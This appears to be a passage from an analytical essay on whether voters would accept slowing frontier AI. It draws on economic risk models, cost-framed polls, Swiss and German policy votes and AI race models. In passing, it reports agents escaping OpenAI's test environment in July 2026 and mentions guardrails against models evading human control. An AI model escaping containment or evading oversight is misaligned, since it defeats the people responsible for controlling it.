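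The model also implies that richer and poorer voters should disagree. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption, and someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times. At a 2% annual risk, the poorer person should accept the AI, because the expected loss is worth 5% of their consumption and the gain is 10%. The richer person should refuse it. The median American consumes less than the average, which a few very high consumers pull up, and so should be a little more willing to accept the risk than someone at the average. These conclusions hold only if AI raises everybody's income at the same rate.

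### Bostrom's case against waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers the deaths that would occur while people wait for superintelligent AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligent AI could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. He compares developing AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people alive today, not future generations.

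Bostrom's simplest calculation uses the same rule and measures value in years of life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The 97% limit is far above Jones's limits because Bostrom assumes much longer lives and here counts a year in the distant future as much as next year. Discounting the future by 3% a year, as he does in a later version, lowers the limit to about 44%.

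Bostrom then asks how long people should wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a year's wait raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 82%. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each would lose an 80% chance of a very long life, which lowers the average person's chance by about two percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year's wait adds five points and subtracts little more than one. The best delay is a little over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. If the risk starts at 5%, people should launch at once. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already concluded that selfish actors should accept larger risks than would be rational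 for humanity as a whole.

The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Voters who accepted this reasoning might oppose slowing the frontier today and support a pause later.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, partly because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, for example by moving the work to less careful countries or by exempting the military. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds Bostrom's view that a government moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a broad political movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

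The best timing also differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should usually want AI sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If AI offered everyone 20 extra years of life, a 75-year-old with 12 years left should accept a risk of death of up to 63%, while a 25-year-old with 55 years left should accept no more than 27%.

### What the argument leaves out

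Even selfish people usually care about someone else. In the forum discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom ignores what ordinary people want, such as for their children to have happy lives or for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that he had deliberately studied one moral perspective among several.

The results change a lot if people care even moderately about future generations. Another participant reran the simplest version of the timing model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the future safer. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. People would give up 112 expected years but still expect to live about 1,000.

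Bostrom doubts that voters care this much. He argued in the discussion that voters and governments give little weight to people who may exist in future millennia, or even to foreigners alive today. His critics pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste, which governments plan for over decades or centuries. Both can be right, since governments plan for the distant future but spend much less on it than on the present.

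Bostrom accepts that medical progress without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years, because fewer people would die in the meantime. But he does not estimate how likely such progress is. If ordinary medicine, or narrower AI tools for biology, can provide much of the benefit, voters would lose far fewer years of life from slowing the frontier than his main results suggest.

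People also disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom as mostly in favor of rushing and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65. Someone who put the starting risk at 80% could accept Bostrom's simplest timing model and still want to wait almost 14 years, if the risk fell by a tenth each year. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the risk, not about whether to count the people who would die during a delay.

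Another objection is that Bostrom's calculations assume everyone gets the longer life. A forum participant asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got it. The world's average life expectancy would then rise by only a few hours. If a tenth of the population could expect 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would rise to 176 years. A calculation based on that average would justify a risk of up to 77%, but nine people in ten would be taking that risk without any gain in life expectancy.

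### The average voter and the middle voter

Suppose we line voters up by how much they would gain from faster AI. The person in the middle is the median voter. In a straight vote between fast and slow, the median voter's side wins, because everyone on one side of that person agrees with them. If a few people gain a great deal, the median voter can lose from faster AI even though voters gain on average. Slow can then win, because elections don't weight votes by the size of each person's gain or loss.

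In this invented example, each of 100 voters will earn 50 (in thousands of dollars a year) if AI advances slowly. Fast AI makes five voters rich because they own shares in AI companies. It slightly raises the pay of 35 others and cuts the income of the remaining 60, who lose their jobs and find worse ones. The last column uses Jones's formula with γ = 2, treats income as consumption, and assumes that 50 is today's average.

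| Group | People | Income with slow AI | Income with fast AI | Highest acceptable risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 5 | 50 | 200 | 11% |
| Workers whose pay rises | 35 | 50 | 52 | 0.6% |
| Workers whose pay falls | 60 | 50 | 45 | none |
| Average of all 100 | | 50 | 55.2 | 1.5% |

Fast AI raises average income by about 10%, and someone who gained that much should accept a small risk of catastrophe to get it. But the median voter loses 10%, so slow AI wins by 60 votes to 40 even if everyone is certain that fast AI is safe.

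Real voters rarely know which group they will be in. Suppose they all think they are equally likely to end up in any of the 100 places. If γ is 1, the gamble on fast AI is as good as a certain income of 51, so they should all vote for it. If γ is 2, the gamble is only as good as a certain income of 49.2, so they should all vote for slow AI. γ determines how much economic risk people should accept here, just as it determined how much extinction risk they should accept in Jones's model.

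Redistribution could reverse the vote. The 40 winners gain 820 between them and the 60 losers lose 300, so the gains are large enough to make everyone better off. Repaying only the losers would take about 37% of the winners' gains, while covering the same losses with an equal payment to all 100 people would take about 61%. But the supporters of fast AI already have 40 votes, so they could win a majority by fully compensating only 11 of the losers. That would take less than 7% of the gains and leave the other 49 losers worse off.

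Voters must also believe they will be paid. If the government promises 6 to someone who will lose 5, that person should vote for fast AI only if they are at least 83% sure of being paid. The job losses may come years before the payments, and a later government could cancel the payments. Dividends from public ownership of AI companies could make the promise more believable, but they would also give voters a financial reason to want AI to grow quickly.

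Sharing medical advances could change more votes than sharing money. If fast AI also halved everyone's death rate, as in Jones's second case, the 60 people who lose a tenth of their income should accept up to about a 24% risk of catastrophe, even without compensation. If only the five shareholders could afford the treatments, those 60 should still vote for slow AI.

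## How support for caution holds up when it costs something

In the invented electorate of 100 people, the 60 who voted for slow AI did so because fast AI would have cut their pay. Real voters who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast give up nothing by saying so, and they might change their minds if caution reduced their income or delayed a medical treatment. The second premise is that the public still wants a slower pace when it has to give something up, so testing it requires evidence from people who faced a loss. Some of that evidence comes from trade-off questions, in which pollsters tell respondents what they would lose through caution before asking whether they want it. The rest comes from other fields, where voters had something to lose.

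### Polls that name a cost

In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to keep the United States ahead in AI and other technologies, surveyed adults about AI rules and the pace of development. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Keeping the rules had the support of 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans and independents. The nonprofit had no obvious interest in exaggerating support for caution, which makes the result more credible than similar figures from groups that campaign for a pause.

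However, the wording favoured the status quo. Respondents could *maintain* rules or reduce them, although there was no federal law on frontier AI in 2025, and Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both the rules and the lead. Many of them may have seen no conflict between the two.

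A Harris poll that year included a drawback with each option. According to Axios' *Americans to business*, 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if that led to mistakes. Support for the slow option was highest among baby boomers (91%) and lowest among millennials (63%). But the slow option's wording included getting AI right, which no delay can guarantee.

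Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then rated them again with drawbacks attached, and finally chose between principles that might conflict. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that support barely moved in the second step, when 86% still rated trust and verification important even if they slowed innovation. Respondents could rate every principle as important in the first two steps, but majorities shrank in the third, when they had to choose. Child safety was the top priority in the ratings, yet respondents split over whether companies should have to verify children's products before launch or could release them faster and monitor them afterwards.

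Fathom drew two different conclusions from this survey. Its newsletter said that Americans want trust and accountability even if that means moving more slowly, while the executive summary of its report said that they want safeguards "but not at the cost of speed, control, or American leadership". The newsletter describes the ratings, and the summary seems to give more weight to the forced choices. The forced choices are better for predicting a vote, because a voter has to accept or reject a law along with its drawbacks.

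Support fell most sharply on slowing the frontier itself. When Fathom mentioned no tradeoff, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, until people understood the risks better. Only 47% supported international cooperation to manage such a slowdown, and that fell to 34% if the United States had to give up some control over its own decisions, Axios reported.

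Respondents also prefer forms of caution that require less sacrifice when a pollster offers them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which would slow the frontier if it worked. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban was therefore 42 points lower when voters could have safeguards without giving up more powerful AI.

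That result depends heavily on what respondents were told the standards would do. The AI Policy Institute told them that companies would have to build in guardrails to stop their models from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. Anyone who believed this could expect nearly all the safety of a ban while giving up much less. If regulators could not deliver such guardrails, the choice would be closer to the one between a ban and no regulation, where most voters chose the ban. Voters may have preferred standards to a ban more because they trusted the standards to work than because they valued powerful AI.

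### The seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to test what people want from AI rules. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent chose between two regulatory proposals nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. A proposal aimed either to protect people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

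Respondents chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often if it aimed at safety than if it aimed at innovation. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. It was widest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, narrower in India, and too small to distinguish reliably from zero in China. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, favoured safety more strongly.

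A 12-point difference means that people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. In roughly 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. Excluding those pairs, people chose safety over innovation by about 60% to 40%, a clear majority but far from Gallup's 80% to 9%. The results may differ partly because Lundgren and Tallberg introduced each topic with a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, and because "innovation" is a more appealing alternative than fewer rules or more mistakes.

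The table compares these results with a question that mentions no cost. In Verasight's 2025 survey, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 1,509 adults were asked whether they favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place.

| Survey, all from 2025 | Cost of caution in the question | Chose caution | Chose the alternative | Unsure |
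|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | none | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| Vigers and Lall | slower AI development | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Axios, Harris poll | delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% | none reported |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, seven countries | less emphasis on innovation | about 60% | about 40% | not an option |

The policies differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But caution did better in the two American polls that mentioned a downside than in the one that did not, which suggests that respondents did not consider the downsides very serious.

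### Why "more slowly" is a weak price

The prospect of slower AI development deters people from supporting rules only if they want the speed they would give up. In 2026 about 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, so for them slower development was a benefit. If the same proportion of Gallup's sample held that view and all of them chose to keep the rules, they would account for 64 of the 80 points of support for the rules. Of the remaining 36 people in every 100, 16 would have chosen the rules and at most nine would have chosen speed. So caution may lead even among people who don't want AI to slow down, but by a much smaller margin, and with many of them undecided.

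"More slowly" also doesn't specify how much slower. It could mean the six weeks by which Anthropic put off its next training run or a delay of 20 years. In Jones's model, the right choice depends on how much growth people would lose and how much risk they would avoid, and none of these polls included either figure. Respondents could also assume that technology companies would bear the losses. The harm to a patient whose treatment arrives five years late is hard to see, even for the patient, because nobody knows which treatments faster AI would have produced.

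No published experiment appears to have tested whether people would still support slowing the frontier if it meant losing money, jobs or medical advances. The closest studies tested trade-offs on other questions. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, showed 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China pairs of algorithms and asked which one the authorities should prohibit. He varied the jobs each algorithm would create or destroy, along with its effects on privacy, discrimination and other matters. In the most severe version, the respondent and others like them would face a significant risk of unemployment. Both the economic and the ethical features strongly affected which algorithm people chose to ban.

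The experiment only partly measures what people would give up for caution, because banning an algorithm gives up the jobs it would create but prevents the job losses it would cause. Respondents also had to ban one of two algorithms, so their answers don't show whether they would have banned either if they could have kept both. Ehret collected the data in 2019, when few people had used anything like ChatGPT.

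A second study varied consumer prices. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. All read about a firm that introduced labour-saving technology. Some read only about lost jobs and wages, others also read, in general terms, about new jobs and possibly lower prices, and a third group saw exact figures. Prices mattered more than jobs or wages. People were much more likely to call the firm's decision fair when the product became 20% to 50% cheaper.

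The results suggest that voters would view fast AI more favourably if it visibly made things cheaper. But all three groups wanted much the same government response, so the results do not suggest that voters would abandon the policies they favour. People who read about the benefits in general terms considered automation fairer than those who saw the figures did, perhaps because they imagined larger gains. A warning that caution would "delay breakthroughs" might therefore worry people more than a precise estimate of the delay.

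Delayed medical progress is probably the most persuasive objection that opponents of a slowdown could raise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on medical research, while 19% expect this for the economy. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, majorities called the benefits of advanced AI good reasons to develop it and the risks good reasons not to. People who hold both views have not yet had to decide which reason is stronger. An experiment could make them decide by presenting each respondent with a slowdown that has a randomly chosen household cost, delay to new treatments and reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Researchers could then estimate how much delay people will accept for a given gain in safety.

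### Two Swiss votes on gene technology

Swiss voters have decided directly whether to restrict a new technology that frightened them. In Switzerland, 100,000 citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment, which passes if it wins a majority of voters and a majority of cantons (states).

On 7 June 1998, two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected the Gene Protection Initiative, and it lost in every canton. It would have banned genetically modified animals, the release of genetically modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. The country's large drug industry, which includes Novartis and Roche, warned that research and jobs would move abroad. Scientists, who rarely demonstrate, marched against the initiative. Parliament had by then asked the government to tighten the law on gene technology, so voters could reject the ban and still expect some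 regulation. Likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey faced a similar choice between a ban and standards, and chose standards by about three to one.

On 27 November 2005 the Swiss voted on a much narrower measure, a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops and keeping genetically modified animals on farms. The government and parliament opposed it, but 55.7% of voters and every canton accepted it. Voters gave up very little. Swiss farmers were not growing such crops, many of them supported the measure, laboratories could continue their research, and shops could still import modified food. Parliament has since extended the moratorium several times, including in 2012, even though a national research programme had just reported no health or environmental danger from the crops. The programme also expected them to bring Swiss farmers little profit, which helps to explain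 why few people pressed parliament to end the ban.

The Swiss thus protected an industry that supported many jobs and restrained one that barely existed. Cost is a plausible reason, but the two votes differ in other ways. The 1998 ban would have been permanent and affected medical research, while the 2005 measure was temporary and concerned food. Between the votes, an outbreak of mad cow disease in Europe also made people more suspicious of industrial farming.

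A ban on superintelligence in the United States would resemble the 1998 initiative more than the 2005 one. American companies lead the field, employ well-paid people and attract huge investment, and opponents can credibly warn that a ban would send work abroad and delay cures. A moratorium in a country with no frontier developers would be closer to the 2005 initiative, since it would close nothing, but for the same reason it would do little to slow the frontier.

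A campaign to restrain AI could benefit from some industry support. The gene technology industry's leaders and most of its scientists opposed the 1998 initiative, whereas in 2026 heads of AI companies have themselves asked for a slower pace. They have not asked for a ban, however, and a company that supports a shared limit in principle can still campaign against a particular law.

### German opinion when gas ran short

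German opinion on nuclear power shows what can happen when an old decision suddenly becomes more expensive. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, most Germans wanted to give up nuclear power, and that June the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted 513 to 79 to close the last plants by the end of 2022. Cheap Russian gas made this easier to afford. Then Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut its gas deliveries over the following months, and Germans faced soaring bills and possible rationing in winter.

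In August 2022 the polling institute Infratest dimap, working for the public broadcaster ARD, asked what should happen to Germany's three remaining nuclear plants. Only 15% wanted to close them on schedule, while 41% wanted to keep them running for a few more months and 41% wanted to use nuclear power for longer. When the plants closed in April 2023, 59% told the same institute that closing them was wrong and 34% that it was right. Pollsters worded their questions differently over the years, so the size of the swing is uncertain, but majority opinion had clearly reversed.

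Fear of nuclear accidents had also had 11 years to fade, so the gas shortage may not explain the whole change. Whatever the causes, the majority for caution disappeared after caution became expensive. Support for slowing AI could disappear in a similar way if a slowdown coincided with a recession or a war, even one the slowdown had not caused.

The comparison is also weaker because closing the German reactors removed a source of electricity that households already used. A slower frontier would let people keep the AI they have and would delay only systems that nobody has built yet. People usually mind a loss more than missing out on a gain, which is one reason to expect less resistance to delaying the next model than to switching off the current one. That difference would shrink if businesses had already planned around the next model.

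German policy barely followed public opinion. The government kept the nuclear plants open for three and a half months beyond the original deadline, then closed them against the wishes of the majority. A restriction already in law with a set date can survive a shift in opinion that would have stopped it from passing. Advocates of slower AI could conclude that they should legislate while caution is popular, though opponents could reply that such a law would bind people who no longer wanted it.

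### Household costs and other countries' participation

Researchers have tested how public support for climate agreements changes with the cost to households, but nobody has yet done the same for an AI slowdown. *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) reports conjoint experiments in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The experiments varied the monthly cost to an average household, how countries would share the costs, how many countries would take part, how far emissions would fall, and what would happen to countries that broke their promises. In the American version, the household cost ranged from $53 to $267 a month, or 0.5% to 2.5% of national income.

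Support for a climate agreement fell steadily as the household cost rose, and cost had a larger effect than any other feature. Support rose when more countries took part and when the agreement imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets. These effects were similar in all four countries, even though concern about climate change differed among them. A stated monthly cost can therefore change opinion in a way that the phrase "more slowly" has not, and some of the lost support can be recovered if other countries pay too.

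A slowdown in AI has a similar structure, because the country that slows bears the cost and everyone shares the reduction in risk. Participation may matter even more for AI, because a single rival that keeps training could reach dangerous capabilities almost as soon as if nobody had slowed, whereas each country that cuts its emissions reduces the total a little whatever the others do. Bechtel and Scheve's respondents could also picture what they were paying for, since governments had been explaining climate change to them for two decades.

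In Fathom's results, support fell when the question included international cooperation, probably because cooperation meant something different there than in the climate experiment. In the climate experiment, more participants meant that more countries shared the burden, while Fathom's question emphasized the control that the United States would give up. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation, while Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules. The two countries whose agreement matters most are thus the two whose citizens are least drawn to a joint approach. Some polls ask voters whether they would accept strict rules at the risk of losing the lead to China, and Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling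 Behind China)* that most would.

### Precaution without credit, and costs that come early

A government that prevents a disaster may get no credit for it. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness beforehand. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians therefore have an electoral reason to spend too little on prevention.

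Slowing the frontier is a form of preparedness. If it worked, no catastrophe would happen, and voters would see only what they had given up. A president who waited for an accident and then responded firmly might gain more votes than one who had prevented it. This could happen even if 80% of people told Gallup that they wanted safety rules, because people usually think less about prevention when they vote than when a pollster asks about it.

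Preparedness grants are an imperfect parallel because few voters know whether their county received money to strengthen a levee, and those who know may be unable to tell whether officials spent it well. A national law that delayed the best-known AI companies would be much more visible. People also saw a small example of the danger when agents escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, whereas residents of a county that has never flooded have seen none. Voters might credit a politician for preventing a larger version of something they had already seen.

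Healy and Malhotra's finding is discouraging for caution only if the drawbacks of caution come before its benefits. With AI, some of the harms of moving fast also come early, such as lost jobs and higher electricity bills caused by nearby data centers' power use. Only 14% of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Most do expect AI to speed up medical research, but that benefit will take years to reach patients. A voter who considers only what happens before the next election could therefore favour restraint for reasons unrelated to extinction.

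But these early harms come mostly from AI that companies are already selling. Workers who lose their jobs to today's models gain nothing immediate from a delay in training the next one, so they may ask for other help instead. Fathom found that 84% of Americans supported retraining programmes for workers, and respondents in all three of Magistro and colleagues' groups preferred retraining to every other policy on offer, including a tax on automation. When Fathom asked people to choose, 59% preferred active support for workers and 32% preferred to let the market adapt. A government could provide this support without delaying the training of new models.

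Electricity bills are more closely tied to frontier development, because developers need data centers both to serve customers and to train new models. A household that objects to its bill can oppose a nearby data center without having any view about superintelligence.

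## How rivalry with China changes the choice

A voter might accept slower growth or later cures for the sake of caution and still refuse to let China build the most powerful AI first. The income a country loses depends on how much it slows down, but whether it loses its lead also depends on whether its rival slows down too. If the United States and China both slow down, neither falls behind, but if only the United States does, Americans accept slower growth and later cures and may still face the same dangers from Chinese systems.

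The security argument against slowing AI rests on three claims: the first country to build far more capable AI will gain lasting power over the others, China is close enough to be that country, and China would keep going if the United States stopped. Someone who accepts all three can still support a slowdown that includes China. A poll that doesn't mention China counts this person as a supporter of a slowdown, even though they would vote against a law that restrained only American companies.

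### A race in which both sides cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how rivals who all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. In the rivalry with China, the teams are two countries.

Each country has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each country then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a country down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the country with the higher score builds the AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, the AI has an 80% chance of working as intended and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a country doesn't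 mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that μ and e are both 1 and that neither country knows how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one country cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Its rival has the same reason to cut, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. They stop there because a country that cut to 0.4 alone would lower its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.238. At that level each country still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

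The general formula comes from balancing the gain and the loss from a small cut in safety. With n countries, a cut of size x raises a country's chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level they all share. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by x whenever that country wins, which happens one time in n. The two effects balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

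and countries choose complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. Lower enmity therefore makes the race safer, and more competitors make it more dangerous. Precautions also increase when μ is large, because a country then gains little by skimping on them.

Knowing more about the race makes it more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| | Nobody knows any country's capability | Each country knows only its own | Every country knows them all |
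|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two countries, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three countries, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

A country that knows its capability is low takes more risk to compensate. When both countries' capabilities are public, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it chooses a safety level of 0.5, its rival can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2, and gains by doing so. If the leader chooses 0.3, the rival would have to abandon every precaution to catch up, which would guarantee a disaster, so it doesn't try.

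Public opinion could enter this model through e, the dread of a rival's victory. Voters would push the government to take fewer precautions if they dread a Chinese victory more than their officials do, and more precautions if they dread it less. The model doesn't show which is more likely. It also treats the race as a single decision, although governments can watch each other and adjust for years.

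### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each country's own interests. The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

Their model has two countries, and each either races or pauses. If a country wins by racing, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes that risk but slows the country down. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe harms both countries by C, which can be much larger than 1. The last variable, σ, is uncertainty about the technology. A slight lead almost guarantees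 victory when σ is small, but the outcome depends more on luck as σ grows.

A country should pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. It should pause even though its rival is racing if

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

For two evenly matched countries, q is 0.5. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the first formula gives 1.6 and the second gives 8.9. If a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, each country should race whatever the other does. If it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each should pause whatever the other does. Between those values, each should copy its rival, so neither has a reason to switch alone, whether both are pausing or both are racing. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, since each country would pause if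 it believed the other would.

| Two evenly matched countries | Always race if C is | Copy the rival if C is | Always pause if C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

A country with a large enough lead, however, can gain from slowing down alone. If it is ahead by 0.3, twice the head start that racing gives, it still wins 82% of the time when it pauses and its rival races. It should therefore pause however mild the catastrophe would be, while its rival should race unless C is above 3.9. The chance of catastrophe is then about 3%, compared with 15% if both race. Roussel and colleagues call the outcome where only the leader pauses Subversion, because the weaker country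 exploits the leader's restraint.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Dividing W by 1 + C converts Roussel and colleagues' payoffs into the older model's enmity. For example, a W of 1 and a C of 1.6 give an enmity of about 0.38, at which two countries would choose complete safety in the first column of the table from *Racing to the Precipice*. In both models, countries race when they fear defeat nearly as much as catastrophe, and hold back when they fear catastrophe much more.

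Jones's figures allow a rough estimate of C for a selfish voter. With γ at 2, a life without advanced AI is worth 325, and a life with AI that speeds up growth and halves the death rate is worth 458. Suppose a safe Chinese victory would leave an American's life unchanged. An American victory would then add 133 to the value of that person's life and a catastrophe would take away 325, so C is about 2.4, and they should want the United States to copy China. If living under Chinese dominance would instead lower the value of their life by 50, or about 15%, C falls to 1.5 and they should want to race even if China pauses. If AI brought only faster growth, and a Chinese victory changed nothing, C would be about 19 and they should want to pause even if China raced. A moderate disagreement about how bad Chinese dominance would be, or about how much AI would improve medicine, is therefore enough to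 change which policy a selfish voter should want.

The model understates the harm a pause would do. It assumes that if both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without risk or delay. Its "pause" therefore means careful development and leaves out the deaths and lost income that Bostrom and Jones count. The model also assumes that each country can see what the other has chosen. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real government consists of many competing people, and that a party facing an election every four years may prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest.

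The paper's evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control is mostly from 2023 and 2024: open letters, a poll, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and a series of international summits. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Americans' concern about AI has barely changed since 2023. A high enough C would make a moratorium rational, but the paper doesn't show that either government believes C is that high.

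### What people say when a pollster names China

Between 12 and 15 December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully, to manage potential risks to the United States, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development and two in ten chose rapid development. Men, Republicans and voters aged 65 and over were more likely to choose rapid development than women, Democrats and voters under 30, but a majority of every group chose careful development.

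The Harris poll described earlier found almost the same split when the drawback was delayed breakthroughs. Naming China in the Fox question doesn't seem to have shifted opinion towards speed, although the two polls also differed in other ways. The Fox question presented China as a reason to hurry but did not tell voters that caution would put the United States behind, so someone could choose "careful" and assume that the country would still win.

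Other answers suggest that many people do assume this. In the Gallup survey, large majorities wanted both safety rules and a lead over other countries, and in the AP-NORC poll far fewer people gave high importance to competing with China than to keeping AI under human control. The polls that Swartz described come closer to a real test, because voters heard that strict rules might let China take the lead. Most still chose the rules. But a risk of losing the lead is easier to accept than a certainty, and strict rules need not stop anyone from training a model.

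A better survey would ask the same people whether American companies should slow down if Chinese companies do the same under inspection, and whether American companies should slow down if Chinese companies don't. The difference between the answers would measure how much support for slowing down depends on Chinese companies doing the same. No published poll on AI appears to have asked both questions.

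*Beyond Killer Robots*, a study of military AI, offers indirect evidence about why people who fear AI might still want their country to have it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. In every country people were more accepting of the non-lethal uses and liked the fully autonomous weapon least.

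Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but those people supported it slightly more. Each additional point on the seven-point scale of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 more support, compared with 0.45 for belief in AI's benefits and 0.17 for general willingness to use military force. The researchers suggest that the reason could be a security dilemma, in which one country's attempts to protect itself make others feel less safe and prompt them to arm as well. People who think that AI is powerful and that other countries are already building it may conclude that their own country needs it.

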